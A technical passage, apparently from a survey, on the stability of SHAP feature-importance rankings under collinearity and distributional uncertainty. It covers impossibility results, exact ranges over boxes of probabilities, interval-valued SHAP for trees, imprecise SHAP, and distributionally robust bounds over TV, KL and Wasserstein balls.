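Many users care only about which feature comes first. Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026), in *The Attribution Impossibility*, proved that collinearity can make a satisfactory ranking impossible under any removal rule. They consider global importance, such as the average absolute Shapley value, and ask for three properties:

- Faithful: if feature $j$ has a higher score than feature $k$ in a model, the ranking puts $j$ above $k$.
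- Stable: the same ranking applies to every model that training might produce.
- Complete: the ranking orders every pair of features, with no ties.

The theorem assumes that for any two features $j$ and $k$ in a correlated group, training can produce one model that scores $j$ higher and another that scores $k$ higher. This assumption is called the Rashomon property. In the proof, a complete ranking must put one of the two features first, say $j$. Stability requires the same order for both models, but faithfulness to the second model requires putting $k$ first.

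Showing when the assumption holds is difficult. Suppose that swapping $j$ and $k$ leaves the distribution of the data unchanged, and that the training procedure treats the two features the same way. Then for any model that gives them unequal scores, there is an equally accurate and equally likely model with those scores swapped, so two retrained models rank the features in opposite orders half of the time. Caraker and colleagues surveyed 77 public data sets and found unstable rankings in 68% of them.

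They extend the theorem to conditional scores when the two features have equal causal effects on the outcome and symmetric positions in the causal graph. They conclude that switching to conditional SHAP gives no advantage at the boundary between stable and unstable rankings. The theorem is correct, but this conclusion goes further than their evidence supports.

The theorem treats large and small reversals alike. The table compares the average absolute scores for the models $2x_1+x_3$ and $2x_2+x_3$, again using the two noisy measurements with correlation 0.99.

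| Model | Marginal: feature 1 | Marginal: feature 2 | Conditional: feature 1 | Conditional: feature 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $2x_1+x_3$ | 1.60 | 0 | 0.83 | 0.79 |
| $2x_2+x_3$ | 0 | 1.60 | 0.79 | 0.83 |

The order of the two features flips between the models under both rules. The marginal scores would lead a reader to opposite conclusions about the two models, but the conditional scores would show two nearly equal features each time. As the correlation approaches 1, the gap between the conditional scores disappears. At exactly 1, which the theorem excludes, the features always tie, so no model can reverse their order. Conditional removal therefore limits changes in the size of the scores most where collinearity is worst, which agrees with Miroshnikov and colleagues' continuity result.

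The experiment behind the claim used the interventional mode of the shap software package, which averages over background data and is therefore a form of marginal removal, so it did not test conditional removal either. Caraker and colleagues acknowledge that this mode is not a definitive test of conditional attribution. They compared it with the package's other version of TreeSHAP, which they call marginal. For each setting, they trained 20 boosted-tree models on features with a correlation of 0.9 and measured the flip rate, the share of model pairs that ordered the two features differently.

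| Difference in causal effects | Flip rate, "marginal" | Flip rate, interventional |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50.5% | 50.5% |
| 0.1 | 47.9% | 33.7% |
| 0.2 or more | 0% | 0% |

Caraker and colleagues read this as a sharp transition at which both methods become stable together. However, the methods differ by 14 percentage points in the middle row, and there are no settings between 0.1 and 0.2 to show how sharp the transition is. Another of their experiments, also at a correlation of 0.9, gave a flip rate of 48% at a difference of 0.2 and 19% at 0.7. It is therefore uncertain where the boundary lies and how true conditional scores behave near it.

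The theorem does rule out using conditional removal to rank one feature above another when the two are interchangeable in the data. Caraker and colleagues recommend averaging absolute scores over at least 25 retrained models and reporting ties. Like bootstrapping, this addresses variation between models but not a sampler error that all the models share.

Miroshnikov and colleagues propose scoring groups of dependent features instead. Each group is a single player in the Shapley formula, so the analyst removes or keeps all of its features together. If the groups are independent of one another, conditional and marginal removal give the same group scores. The analyst then needs no conditional distribution, and the hybrid rows are realistic. In the example with two noisy measurements, the pair's joint score differs by only 0.14 in root mean square between $x_1+x_2+x_3$ and $2x_1+x_3$, while each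 feature's marginal score differs by 1.00.

Grouping also reduces the number of coalitions from $2^d$ to $2^k$ for $k$ groups. Miroshnikov and colleagues cluster the features using a measure of dependence that also detects nonlinear relationships, such as $X_2=X_1^2$, that a correlation can miss. If some dependence remains between groups, the two rules agree only approximately. The scores also no longer distinguish features within a group, which leaves little to report in some data sets. For example, most or all of the features in the strongly correlated abalone data would probably end up in one group.

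## Ranges of scores over a set of plausible distributions

An analyst who can't settle on one distribution can specify an uncertainty set, which contains every distribution that seems plausible, and report the lowest and highest scores they produce. A wide range means the score depends heavily on which of these distributions is used. If the range includes both positive and negative scores, even the direction of the feature's effect is in doubt. Unlike bootstrap spread, the range can account for misspecification if the set contains the true distribution.

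Some uncertainty sets contain every distribution within a given distance of the fitted one. Cifuentes, Bertossi and colleagues (2024), in *The Distributional Uncertainty of the SHAP Score in Explainable Machine Learning*, use a simpler set that lets them find the exact range of SHAP scores.

### The score as a polynomial

Cifuentes and colleagues study models whose features and output are each 0 or 1. They assume that the features are independent, so conditional and marginal removal agree, and the distribution depends only on the probability $p_k$ that each feature $k$ equals 1. Giving each $p_k$ an interval produces a box of plausible distributions.

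Under these assumptions the value function is

$$v(S)=\sum_{x'_{\bar S}}f(x_S,x'_{\bar S})\prod_{k\in\bar S}p_k^{x'_k}(1-p_k)^{1-x'_k},$$

where the sum runs over all possible values of the removed features. Each probability appears only once in each product, so $v(S)$ changes along a straight line when one probability varies and the others stay fixed. Shapley values are weighted sums of these $v(S)$ and have the same property. Cifuentes and colleagues call the resulting function the SHAP polynomial.

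Some corner of the box has the highest score. From any starting point, the score follows a straight line as one probability varies while the others stay fixed, so one end of that probability's interval gives a score at least as high. Moving each probability in turn to such an end leads to a corner without ever lowering the score. By the same argument, some corner has the lowest score. The argument applies to models that output probabilities as well as those that output only 0 or 1.

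In Cifuentes and colleagues' example, a model with three features outputs 1 if at most one of them is 1. The input to explain is $(0,0,0)$. If the analyst knows two of the features, the output must be 1. If only feature 1 is known, the output is 0 when the other two are both 1, so $v(\{1\})=1-p_2p_3$. Putting all the coalitions into the Shapley formula gives

$$\phi_3=\tfrac16\,p_3\,(3p_1+3p_2-4p_1p_2),$$

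and the other two scores have the same form. Suppose that $p_1$ is between ⅓ and ½, $p_2$ is exactly 1, and $p_3$ is between ⅓ and ⅔. The box has four corners:

| $p_1$ | $p_3$ | $\phi_1$ | $\phi_2$ | $\phi_3$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ⅓ | ⅓ | 0.148 | 0.259 | 0.148 |
| ⅓ | ⅔ | 0.130 | 0.352 | 0.296 |
| ½ | ⅓ | 0.222 | 0.306 | 0.139 |
| ½ | ⅔ | 0.194 | 0.361 | 0.278 |

Feature 3's score therefore ranges from 5/36 (0.139) to 8/27 (0.296).

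### Why overlapping ranges can still have a fixed order

In the table, feature 2 ranges from 0.259 to 0.361, which overlaps with feature 3's range. A reader might conclude that either feature could be the more important one. But feature 2 scores higher at every corner, and in fact everywhere in the box, because

$$\phi_2-\phi_3=\tfrac12\,p_1\,(p_2-p_3),$$

and $p_2$ is always larger than $p_3$ here. Cifuentes and colleagues say that one feature dominates another if its score is at least as high under every distribution in the box.

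The ranges overlap because their ends come from different distributions. Feature 2 has its lowest score when $p_3=⅓$ and feature 3 has its highest when $p_3=⅔$, so no single distribution produces both. A better way to compare two features is to compute the range of the difference between their scores. This difference is also linear in each probability, so its extremes are at corners too. Across the plausible distributions, feature 2's score exceeds feature 3's by 0.056 to 0.167.

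Features 1 and 3 have no fixed order because the difference between their scores, $\frac12p_2(p_1-p_3)$, is positive at some corners and negative at others. If two features' ranges don't overlap, as with features 1 and 2, their order is certain without further calculation.

### Why exact ranges are hard to compute

Checking every corner is easy with 8 features, which have 256 corners, but 30 features have more than a billion. Cifuentes and colleagues ask whether a faster method exists for four questions about a box:

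- Largest score: can the feature's score reach a given threshold?
- Ambiguous sign: is the score positive for some distributions and negative for others?
- Possible irrelevance: is the score zero for some distribution?
- Dominance: does one feature score at least as high as another for every distribution?

How hard it is to compute the range of scores depends partly on the model. For logistic regression, computing a single Shapley value is already intractable, even with independent features. A single score is fast to compute for decision trees when features are independent, so any remaining difficulty comes from the uncertainty about the distribution.

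For trees, the first three questions are NP-complete and dominance is coNP-complete. A problem is in NP if every "yes" answer has a short proof that a computer can check in polynomial time, and in coNP if every "no" answer does. The complete problems are the hardest in their class, and no polynomial-time algorithm can solve them unless P = NP.

The short proofs use one or two corners of the set. One corner with a high enough score proves that the score can reach the threshold, and two corners whose scores have opposite signs prove ambiguity. A corner with a score of at least zero and another with a score of at most zero prove irrelevance, because the score changes continuously between them. A corner where the supposedly dominant feature scores lower disproves dominance.

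Cifuentes and colleagues show that the questions are hard by starting from the vertex cover problem. A vertex cover of a network is a set of nodes that touches every link, and deciding whether a network has a cover of at most $k$ nodes is NP-complete. They create one feature per node and let its probability range from 0 to 1. Each corner of the box corresponds to the set of nodes whose features have probability 0.

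They also construct a small decision tree in which the score of an additional feature has two negative parts: a penalty for each link that the set misses, and a penalty that grows with the number of nodes in the set. The score can reach a chosen threshold only if the network has a cover of at most $k$ nodes, so a fast way to find the largest score would also solve vertex cover.

For a chain of three nodes, $a$–$b$–$c$, and $k=1$, the formula gives the highest score, $-0.033$, to the smallest cover, $\{b\}$, which touches both links. The set $\{a,c\}$ also touches both links but has two nodes, and scores $-0.067$. The set $\{a\}$ misses a link and scores $-0.267$.

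Small changes to the tree shift the score so that it is zero, or just above zero, when a cover of the right size exists. This makes irrelevance and ambiguity hard to decide too. Dominance is also hard, because a feature that the model ignores always scores zero, so checking whether it dominates another feature means checking whether the other feature's score is ever positive.

These results concern the worst case, so some large boxes may still be easy to search. An analyst with too many features for an exact search can also use the general bounds. For independent binary features, the total variation distance between two distributions is at most the sum of the differences in their probabilities. If eight probabilities are each uncertain by ±0.01 and the model outputs 0 or 1, every score is within 0.16 of its value at the centre of the box. This range is usually much wider than necessary, but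 it takes almost no computation.

### Rankings on the California Housing data

Cifuentes and colleagues tested their framework on the California Housing data, which have 20,640 rows and eight features. They made each numerical feature binary by splitting it at its average, and reduced the distance to the ocean to inland or not inland. They trained a decision tree on 70% of the rows to predict whether the median house value was above average, and it was 80% accurate.

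To create a box, they drew five random samples, each containing a given percentage of the rows, and computed how often each feature equalled 1 in each sample. They centred each feature's interval on the median of its five frequencies and extended it by one standard deviation of those frequencies in each direction. They then computed the scores for 20 randomly chosen inputs at all 256 corners of the box.

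For one input, median income and closeness to the ocean were always the two highest-scoring features. With samples of 0.4% of the data, or about 80 rows, their ranges overlapped and their order was uncertain because income scored higher at 4 of the 256 corners. With samples of 6.4%, the ranges separated and closeness to the ocean was certain to rank first.

In the smaller samples, the range for housing age overlapped with those for longitude, latitude and population, yet housing age dominated all three. The overlap between longitude and latitude reflected real uncertainty about their order, since even with 6.4% samples latitude ranked below longitude at 179 corners but not at the other 77.

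Even with 12.8% samples, which together cover about half of the rows, the full ranking for 10 of the 20 inputs still depended on the choice of distribution. A full ranking can change just because two features with scores near zero swap places, so changes among the top features matter more. With 6.4% samples, the top three features for 4 of the 20 inputs still depended on the choice of distribution.

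The boxes have no stated probability of containing the true frequencies. A rough calculation that assumes normally distributed errors suggests each interval would contain its true frequency 85–90% of the time, so the chance that all eight do is lower. The experiment therefore shows how sensitive the rankings are to small changes in the frequencies, but a ranking that holds throughout a box could still be wrong.

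### The independence assumption

The framework's main limitation is that the features are independent under every distribution in the box. In California, longitude and latitude depend on each other because the state runs diagonally from northwest to southeast. Cifuentes and colleagues acknowledge that they have no reason to expect independence in these data. With more rows, the box shrinks, and the range of scores narrows towards the score under independence. An analyst who wants conditional scores can therefore get a narrow range around the wrong number.

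In the earlier binary example with $f=x_1$ and the input $(1,1)$, the correct conditional scores are 0.30 for feature 1 and 0.20 for feature 2. Under independence, feature 2 scores exactly zero throughout any box because the model ignores it. If $p_1$ is between 0.45 and 0.55, feature 1's score ranges from 0.45 to 0.55, so neither feature's range contains its correct score.

Suppose the analyst instead fixes $p_1$ at 0.5 and lets the probability of $X_1=1$ given $X_2=1$, whose true value is 0.90, vary between 0.80 and 0.95. Feature 1's score then ranges from 0.275 to 0.35, and feature 2's from 0.15 to 0.225. Both ranges contain the correct score because the uncertainty set now includes the true dependence between the features.

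Extending this to many features is difficult because dependence between features can make the scores hard to compute even for a single distribution. *On the Tractability of SHAP Explanations* (2020) proves that computing them even for extremely simple models is NP-hard under naive Bayes distributions, in which the only dependence is one variable's influence on all the others. Cifuentes and colleagues give this result as their reason for starting with independent features.

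SHAP scores are easier to compute under some forms of dependence between features. *On the Tractability of SHAP Explanations under Markovian Distributions* (Marzouk and de la Higuera, 2024) gives a polynomial-time method for decision trees when the features form a Markov chain, meaning that each feature depends on the earlier ones only through its immediate predecessor. However, *On the Computational Tractability of the (Many) Shapley Values* (2025) shows that for weighted automata, which read the features in sequence, local conditional scores are NP-hard to compute under the empirical distribution of a data set. They are at least as hard to compute under hidden Markov models, where an unobserved chain generates the features.

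All these results concern the scores for one known distribution. No published method appears to compute exact ranges over a general set of dependent distributions. Gnasso's confidence intervals for global conditional importance allow dependence, but they measure sampling error around one estimate, not the extremes over a set.

Cifuentes and colleagues suggest introducing dependence by adding domain knowledge. The analyst would start with independent features, exclude combinations that break a known rule, and rescale the remaining probabilities. However, the corner argument can then fail. Suppose that two features cannot both be 1, the model is $f=x_1$, and the input is $(0,0)$. Let $p_1$ and $p_2$ be the probabilities before the exclusion, with $p_2=½$. Feature 2's score is

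$$\phi_2=\frac{p_1(1-p_1)}{4-2p_1}.$$

This score is zero at both $p_1=0$ and $p_1=1$, but 0.083 at $p_1=½$. Checking only the corners would give a range of zero width and miss every positive score. The rescaling causes the problem, because it divides each $v(S)$ by a probability that also depends on $p_1$.

### Uncertainty about the model

Ranges can also describe uncertainty about the model. In *But Are You Sure?*, Marx, Park and colleagues (2023) want to explain the best model in a class, but nobody knows exactly which model that is. One of their methods collects all the models whose loss on the data is close to the lowest, then finds the smallest and largest scores among them. If the class is simple enough and the optimisation is exact, this range contains the best model's score with a chosen probability, such as 95%.

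One example of why these ranges are needed has three Gaussian features, two of them highly correlated, and an outcome that depends only on the first. Refitting a linear model to 100 subsamples consistently underestimated the first feature's importance, so the spread of the estimates did not include the correct value. The ranges over plausible distributions did include it, though the version with the strongest guarantee was also the widest.

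Zhu, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Interval-valued SHAP in Tree-Based Models*, vary less of the model. They keep the structure of a decision tree fixed and vary only the outputs of its leaves. Suppose that $N_\ell$ training rows reach leaf $\ell$ and $n_\ell$ of them belong to the class of interest. The leaf's output is the probability $w_\ell=n_\ell/N_\ell$. If $m_\ell$ more rows with unknown labels arrive and none belong to the class, the output falls to $n_\ell/(N_\ell+m_\ell)$. If they all do, it becomes $(n_\ell+m_\ell)/(N_\ell+m_\ell)$. These two limits are also the bounds of the imprecise Dirichlet model, which replaces a single prior belief about the class probabilities with a set of priors. With two unlabelled rows, an output of 0.40 becomes a range of 0.29 to 0.57 in a leaf with 5 training rows, but only 0.398 to 0.402 in a leaf with 500.

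The user chooses the total number $s$ of unlabelled rows, typically 1 or 2, but doesn't know which leaves they would reach. Zhu and colleagues offer two principles for placing them. The pessimistic principle puts the rows wherever they move each end of the score's range furthest outward. The averaging principle assigns a probability to each leaf, such as its share of the training rows, and averages the ends of the range over random placements. The averaging principle never gives a wider range than the pessimistic one.

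### Computing ranges for a tree

With the tree's structure and the removal distribution fixed, each Shapley value is a weighted sum of the leaf outputs:

$$\phi_i=\sum_\ell a_{i\ell}\,w_\ell.$$

The weight $a_{i\ell}$ is the average change in the probability of reaching leaf $\ell$ when feature $i$ becomes known. To find the lowest score, set the outputs of leaves with positive weights to their lower limits and the others to their upper limits. For a given placement of the rows, this reduces the score by

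$$\sum_\ell\alpha_{i\ell}\,\frac{m_\ell}{N_\ell+m_\ell},$$

where $\alpha_{i\ell}$ is $a_{i\ell}w_\ell$ for positive weights and $|a_{i\ell}|(1-w_\ell)$ for negative ones.

The number of possible placements grows quickly, but applying the pessimistic principle doesn't require checking them all. Each additional row in a leaf has less effect than the one before, so a greedy algorithm can find the placement with the lowest score by repeatedly adding a row where it reduces the score most. The same method finds the upper end of the range by adding rows where they increase the score most. Computing each end takes time proportional to $s$ times the number of leaves.

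In Zhu and colleagues' example, four leaves have 60, 50, 30 and 50 rows and $\alpha$ values of 0.60, 0.45, 0.30 and 0.50. The algorithm places the first unlabelled row in leaf 1, which lowers the score by 0.0098. After six rows, it has placed three in leaf 1, one in leaf 3 and two in leaf 4, lowering the score by a total of 0.0575, compared with 0.0558 under the averaging principle.

For a random forest, Zhu and colleagues choose a leaf in each tree separately, so there may be no row that could reach all the chosen leaves. The pessimistic ranges can therefore be wider than necessary, but they still contain the exact ranges. The averaging principle has no such guarantee for forests.

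### What the tree ranges reveal

Zhu and colleagues applied the method with $s=2$ to a tree that predicts diabetes. The table shows the sizes of the three largest scores for a patient whom the tree classified as non-diabetic. All three scores supported that prediction.

| Feature | Score size | Pessimistic range | Averaging range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blood glucose | 0.137 | 0.133–0.141 | 0.135–0.138 |
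| Body mass index | 0.130 | 0.122–0.135 | 0.128–0.131 |
| Age | 0.059 | 0.053–0.073 | 0.057–0.060 |

The pessimistic ranges of glucose and body mass index overlap, so either could be more important, but both clearly rank above age. For a second patient, classified as diabetic, glucose ranks first by a wide margin.

On four data sets, the researchers also compared the widths of the pessimistic ranges with the variation in scores across 100 bootstrap refits. For each prediction, they measured whether the features with the widest ranges also had the scores that varied most between refits. The average rank correlation was 0.80 to 0.92 for random forests and 0.36 to 0.57 for single trees. The ranges can therefore show, with little computation, which of a forest's scores are least stable. However, rank correlation does not measure whether the ranges are the right size, and it would be the same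 if every range were ten times too narrow.

Another experiment used the ranges to identify uninformative features. Tree-based importance scores tend to favour features with many distinct values because these offer more places to split. Zhu and colleagues replaced each score with the smallest magnitude in its range and averaged the results over the test inputs. In a simulation with 5 informative features out of 50, an informative feature outranked an uninformative one 83% of the time, compared with 82% for ordinary SHAP and 85% for a method that uses rows left out of each tree's training sample. The simulation was repeated only five times, so the one-point improvement over ordinary SHAP is weak evidence.

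The method can use any removal rule whose distribution doesn't depend on the leaf outputs, including conditional removal. However, it treats that distribution as exact. In the earlier example of a tree that splits only on a blood marker, path-dependent TreeSHAP wrongly gave the gene variant a score of 0. Knowing the variant never changes the estimated probability of reaching either leaf, so both of the variant's weights are zero. Its range of scores therefore contains only zero, however many unlabelled rows the user adds.

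### Imprecise SHAP

Utkin, Konstantinov and Vishniakov (2021), in *An Imprecise SHAP as a Tool for Explaining the Class Probability Distributions*, allow for uncertainty in the predictions of any model that outputs class probabilities. They replace a predicted distribution $P=(p_1,\dots,p_C)$ over $C$ classes with all the distributions of the form

$$(1-\varepsilon)P+\varepsilon H,$$

where $H$ can be any distribution over the classes. With $\varepsilon=0.15$, a predicted probability of 0.6 becomes a range of 0.51 to 0.66. This set is closely related to the imprecise Dirichlet model, with $\varepsilon=s/(n+s)$ for $n$ observations. If $s=2$, an $\varepsilon$ of 0.15 corresponds to about 11 observations.

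Their score differs from the ordinary Shapley value of a class probability. If $P_S$ is the prediction when only the features in $S$ are known and $P_D$ is the full prediction, feature $i$ contributes

$$\mathrm{dist}(P_S,P_D)-\mathrm{dist}(P_{S\cup\{i\}},P_D)$$

to coalition $S$. A positive contribution means that knowing the feature brings the prediction closer to the final one. Suppose that the final probability of a class is 0.2 and that learning a feature lowers the estimate from 0.6 to 0.4. The feature's contribution is then $+0.2$, whereas the ordinary contribution would be $-0.2$.

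Utkin and colleagues use the Kolmogorov–Smirnov distance, the largest gap between two cumulative distributions, because it reduces the search for the extremes to linear programs, which computers can solve quickly. However, this distance depends on the order of the classes. The distance between $(0.4,0.3,0.3)$ and $(0.2,0.2,0.6)$ is 0.3, but it falls to 0.2 if the last two classes swap places. When the classes have no natural order, as with types of glass, an arbitrary choice of order can therefore affect the scores.

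The method finds the extremes for each coalition separately and then adds them up with the Shapley weights. This makes the ranges too wide, since it may assume different versions of the same prediction in different terms. Utkin and colleagues narrow them by using the fact that the scores must add up to the distance between the average prediction, or another chosen starting prediction, and the full one. If this total lies between $T^L$ and $T^U$, the new limits for feature $k$ are

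$$\max\Bigl(\phi_k^L,\;T^L-\sum_{i\ne k}\phi_i^U\Bigr)\quad\text{and}\quad\min\Bigl(\phi_k^U,\;T^U-\sum_{i\ne k}\phi_i^L\Bigr).$$

For example, suppose that two features have ranges of 0.1–0.5 and 0.2–0.6, and that their total is between 0.5 and 0.6. Feature 1 cannot exceed 0.4, because the total is at most 0.6 and feature 2 contributes at least 0.2. Feature 2 cannot exceed 0.5, because feature 1 contributes at least 0.1. The ranges narrow to 0.1–0.4 and 0.2–0.5.

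Utkin and colleagues tested the method on random forests. In one case, the classes depended on whether a point was inside a circle, and the point to explain was on the circle's left edge. Moving it horizontally changed its class, and the horizontal coordinate received the higher scores, as expected. At $\varepsilon=0.15$, the two coordinates' ranges overlapped. The researchers still judged the horizontal coordinate more important because the overlap was small, but the order could still reverse for some distributions in the set.

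### Choosing features when ranges overlap

For trees, Zhu and colleagues recommend a test that avoids this problem. The difference between two scores is

$$\phi_i-\phi_j=\sum_\ell(a_{i\ell}-a_{j\ell})\,w_\ell,$$

which is another weighted sum of the leaf outputs. The same greedy algorithm therefore finds its range. If the lowest difference is positive, feature $i$ ranks above feature $j$ for every allowed set of outputs, even if their separate ranges overlap. The diabetes example used the simpler test of whether the ranges overlap, so glucose might still dominate body mass index for the first patient.

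When the difference can have either sign, the analyst can report a partial ranking, such as "features 1 and 2 in either order, then feature 3". Zhu and colleagues also suggest increasing $s$ until the group of top features is no longer certain. The largest $s$ before that point indicates how much uncertainty in the leaves the explanation can tolerate.

Sometimes an analyst must pick a feature even though the order is uncertain. Utkin and colleagues describe several rules for this. To find important features cautiously, compare the lower ends of the ranges, so that the chosen feature has the best guaranteed score. To find features to remove, compare the upper ends, because a feature with a low upper end can't matter much. A compromise is to choose the feature with the largest value of

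$$\eta\,\phi^L+(1-\eta)\,\phi^U,$$

where $\eta$ is between 0 and 1 and a larger value means more caution. If one feature ranges from 0.1 to 0.6 and another from 0.25 to 0.4, the rule chooses the first when $\eta$ is below 0.57 and the second when it is above.

The choice of rule can change the explanation substantially. For one protein in a data set on the bacterium *E. coli*, the three features with the highest ordinary scores were "gvh", "lip" and "aac". When features were ranked by the lower ends of their score ranges at $\varepsilon=0.15$, a different feature, "alm1", came first.

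## Worst-case scores within a distance of the fitted distribution

Boxes of probabilities contain only distributions of one particular form. An analyst who can't name the right form can start from the fitted conditional distribution $q$ and consider every distribution within a chosen distance of it. Researchers call this set a ball and the chosen distance its radius. Distributionally robust optimisation, which optimises for the worst distribution in an uncertainty set, supplies methods for finding the extremes. For one coalition, the highest possible value is

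$$\max_p\;\mathbb E_p\bigl[f(x_S,X_{\bar S})\bigr]\quad\text{subject to}\quad \mathrm{dist}(p,q)\le r,$$

and the lowest comes from minimising instead. The average is linear in $p$ and the balls below are convex, so this problem is manageable even though $p$ can have any shape.

### Total variation balls

Changing $q$ into $p$ takes probability away from some values of the removed features and adds the same amount to others. In a total variation ball of radius $r$, that amount is at most $r$. To raise $v(S)$ as much as possible, take it from the lowest predictions and put it all on the highest. If $f_{\max}$ is the highest prediction and $\ell_r$ is the average of the lowest share $r$ of the predictions, the maximum is

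$$\hat v(S)+r\,(f_{\max}-\ell_r).$$

*Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2024) proves an equivalent formula. Suppose a sampler produces the predictions 0.1, 0.2, ..., 1.0 with equal probability. With a radius of 0.2, the worst case moves the probability on 0.1 and 0.2 to 1.0, which raises the average by 0.17. The general bound, $R\cdot\mathrm{TV}$, is 0.18 because it is calculated as if all the moved probability started at the lowest prediction.

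The highest prediction may occur at a combination of features that the sampler never draws. Restricting the ball to distributions over combinations the sampler does draw can narrow the range of scores, but it excludes the true distribution if the sampler misses some real cases.

In the binary example with $f=x_1$ and the input $(1,1)$, suppose $P(X_1=1)$ is known to be 0.5 and the fitted probability of $X_1=1$ given $X_2=1$ is 0.9. A radius of 0.05 lets $v(\{2\})$ vary from 0.85 to 0.95. Each score changes by half as much as $v(\{2\})$, so the score for feature 1 ranges from 0.275 to 0.325 and the score for feature 2 ranges from 0.175 to 0.225. If the fitted probability were 0.8, the same radius would give feature 2 a range of 0.125 to 0.175, which excludes its correct score of 0.20.

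### KL balls

For a KL ball of radius $h$, the maximum over all distributions $p$ reduces to a minimum over a single number:

$$\max_{\mathrm{KL}(p\|q)\le h}\mathbb E_p[f]=\min_{\lambda>0}\Bigl\{\lambda h+\lambda\ln\mathbb E_q\bigl[e^{f/\lambda}\bigr]\Bigr\}.$$

To see why, we can replace the limit on the divergence with a penalty of $\lambda$ per unit. The best distribution under this penalty has a density proportional to $q\,e^{f/\lambda}$, so it gives exponentially more weight to high predictions. Each value of $\lambda$ gives an upper bound on the answer, and the lowest of these bounds equals the answer.

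An analyst who already has draws from the sampler can solve this without calling the model again, by giving draw $k$ a weight proportional to $e^{f_k/\lambda}$ and adjusting $\lambda$ until the weights have a divergence of $h$ from equal weights. *Decision-Theoretic Robustness for Network Models* (2026) uses this procedure on draws from a Bayesian posterior, where it needs only a one-dimensional search.

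For a small radius there is a formula. Lam (2013), in *Robust Sensitivity Analysis for Stochastic Systems*, shows that the maximum is

$$\hat v(S)+\sqrt{2h\,\sigma_S^2}+\frac{\kappa_3}{3\sigma_S^2}\,h+\dots,$$

where $\sigma_S^2$ is the variance of the prediction when the removed features follow $q$, and $\kappa_3$ is its third central moment, which measures skew. For the minimum, the square root has a minus sign.

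In the binary example, with a fitted probability of 0.8 and a true one of 0.9, the divergence is 0.037 and $\sigma_S=0.4$. The square-root term gives a shift of 0.108, and adding the skew term gives 0.101, close to the exact worst case of 0.1, which is also the actual error. Pinsker's inequality gave a looser bound of 0.135 because it uses only the range $R$ of the predictions, and $\sigma_S$ can't exceed $R/2$. The square-root term matches Pinsker's bound only when the predictions sit at their two extremes with equal probability.

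For a linear model and a Gaussian sampler, the square-root term is exact, even though the predictions have no upper limit. In the earlier example with $f=2x_1$ and $x_2=1$, the prediction has a mean of 1.2 and a standard deviation of 1.6 under the fitted distribution. Setting the radius to the actual divergence, 0.10, gives a range of $1.2\pm0.72$, which contains the true value of 1.6.

By this formula, $v(S)$ can shift most where the known features leave the prediction most uncertain. At a radius of 0.01, it can shift by about 0.003 if the prediction has a standard deviation of 0.02 given the known features, but by 0.042 if the standard deviation is 0.3. Revealing another feature can't increase this uncertainty on average over the population, so at a fixed radius the worst-case shift tends to be largest for small coalitions. Larger coalitions may need a larger radius, however, because they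 have fewer similar training rows.

### How the choice of distance changes the range

In *Robustness Measures in Distributionally Robust Optimization*, Gotoh, Kim and Lim (2025) derive how fast the worst case grows as the radius of a ball increases from zero. For KL and other smooth divergences, the rate depends on the outcome's standard deviation. For total variation, it depends on the difference between the outcome's highest and lowest values.

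Total variation and KL limits can give very different worst-case averages when extreme predictions are rare. Suppose the prediction is 0.1 in 99% of draws and 0.9 in the rest. Within a total variation radius of 0.05, the average can rise by 0.04. A KL radius of 0.005 guarantees a total variation distance of at most 0.05, but the average can rise by only 0.009, because making a rare event several times more likely requires a large KL divergence.

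For a Wasserstein ball of radius $r$, *Distributionally Robust Optimization* gives a worst-case shift of exactly $Lr$ if $f$ is convex with Lipschitz constant $L$ and the removed features can take any value. A decision tree has infinite $L$, but its worst-case shift is still finite. Suppose the removed feature is standard normal and the tree's output jumps from 0 to 1 at zero. The most efficient way to raise the average is to move the values just below zero up to the threshold. A radius of 0.01 is enough to raise $v(S)$ from 0.5 to 0.589.

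For some errors, only a Wasserstein ball can usefully contain the true distribution. If $X_2=X_1^2$ and $X_1=2$, then $X_2$ is exactly 4, but the Gaussian sampler draws values spread around 1. The KL divergence is infinite and the total variation distance is 1, its maximum, so no useful KL or total variation ball contains the true distribution. The Wasserstein distance is about 3.0. This radius is large, but for the model $f=x_2$ it gives a range of roughly $-2$ to 4, which just includes the correct value of 4.

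### Why a whole Shapley value is harder

A Shapley value combines many coalition values, and a single joint distribution of the features must produce them all. When the known values have positive probability, each coalition value is a ratio:

$$v(S)=\frac{\sum_{x'_{\bar S}}f(x_S,x'_{\bar S})\,p(x_S,x'_{\bar S})}{\sum_{x'_{\bar S}}p(x_S,x'_{\bar S})}.$$

One such ratio is easy to optimise because the $v(S)$ of a mixture of two joint distributions always lies between their individual values of $v(S)$. A Shapley value is a weighted sum of ratios with different denominators, so it lacks this property.

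In the binary example with $f=x_1$ and the input $(1,1)$, feature 2 scores zero under two joint distributions with independent features, one where each feature equals 1 with probability ¼ and one where that probability is ¾. In an equal mixture of the two, $v(\varnothing)=\frac12$ but $v(\{2\})=\frac58$, so feature 2 scores 0.0625. Finding the worst-case score is therefore a non-convex problem in general, and a step-by-step search can stop at a distribution that is worse than its neighbours but not the worst overall.

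No published method appears to solve the full problem for conditional Shapley values. Cifuentes and colleagues compute exact ranges but assume independent features, and Zhu and colleagues compute them only for uncertainty about the model.

A valid range is still available by bounding each coalition separately. To find the upper end, use the highest $v(S)$ wherever its weight is positive and the lowest wherever it is negative. With a small KL radius $h$ for every coalition, the score can then shift by about

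$$\sqrt{2h}\,\sum_S|A_{jS}|\,\sigma_S,$$

where $A_{jS}$ is the weight of $v(S)$ in the score of feature $j$. The full coalition contributes nothing, and neither does the empty one if the average prediction comes straight from the data.

This range is often too wide because it may use a different joint distribution for each coalition. Let $f=x_1+x_2$, let the input be $(1,1)$, and suppose that each feature equals 1 half of the time. Then $P(X_2=1\mid X_1=1)$ and $P(X_1=1\mid X_2=1)$ must be equal, so their effects cancel and each feature scores 0.5, however strongly the features depend on each other. If the two probabilities can vary separately by up to 0.05 in either direction, the range is 0.45 to 0.55.

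Lam offers a way round non-convexity when the radius is small. In Lam's problem, many inputs must share one unknown distribution, which also makes the exact optimisation non-convex. The largest shift is still about $\sqrt{2h\,\mathrm{Var}(g)}$, where $g$, known as the influence function, measures how the result responds when a little probability moves to a given outcome. The same reasoning should work for a Shapley value if the known values have positive probability. The influence of a row $X$ on the score is then

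$$g(X)=\sum_S A_{jS}\,\frac{\mathbf 1\{X_S=x_S\}}{P(X_S=x_S)}\,\bigl(f(X)-v(S)\bigr).$$

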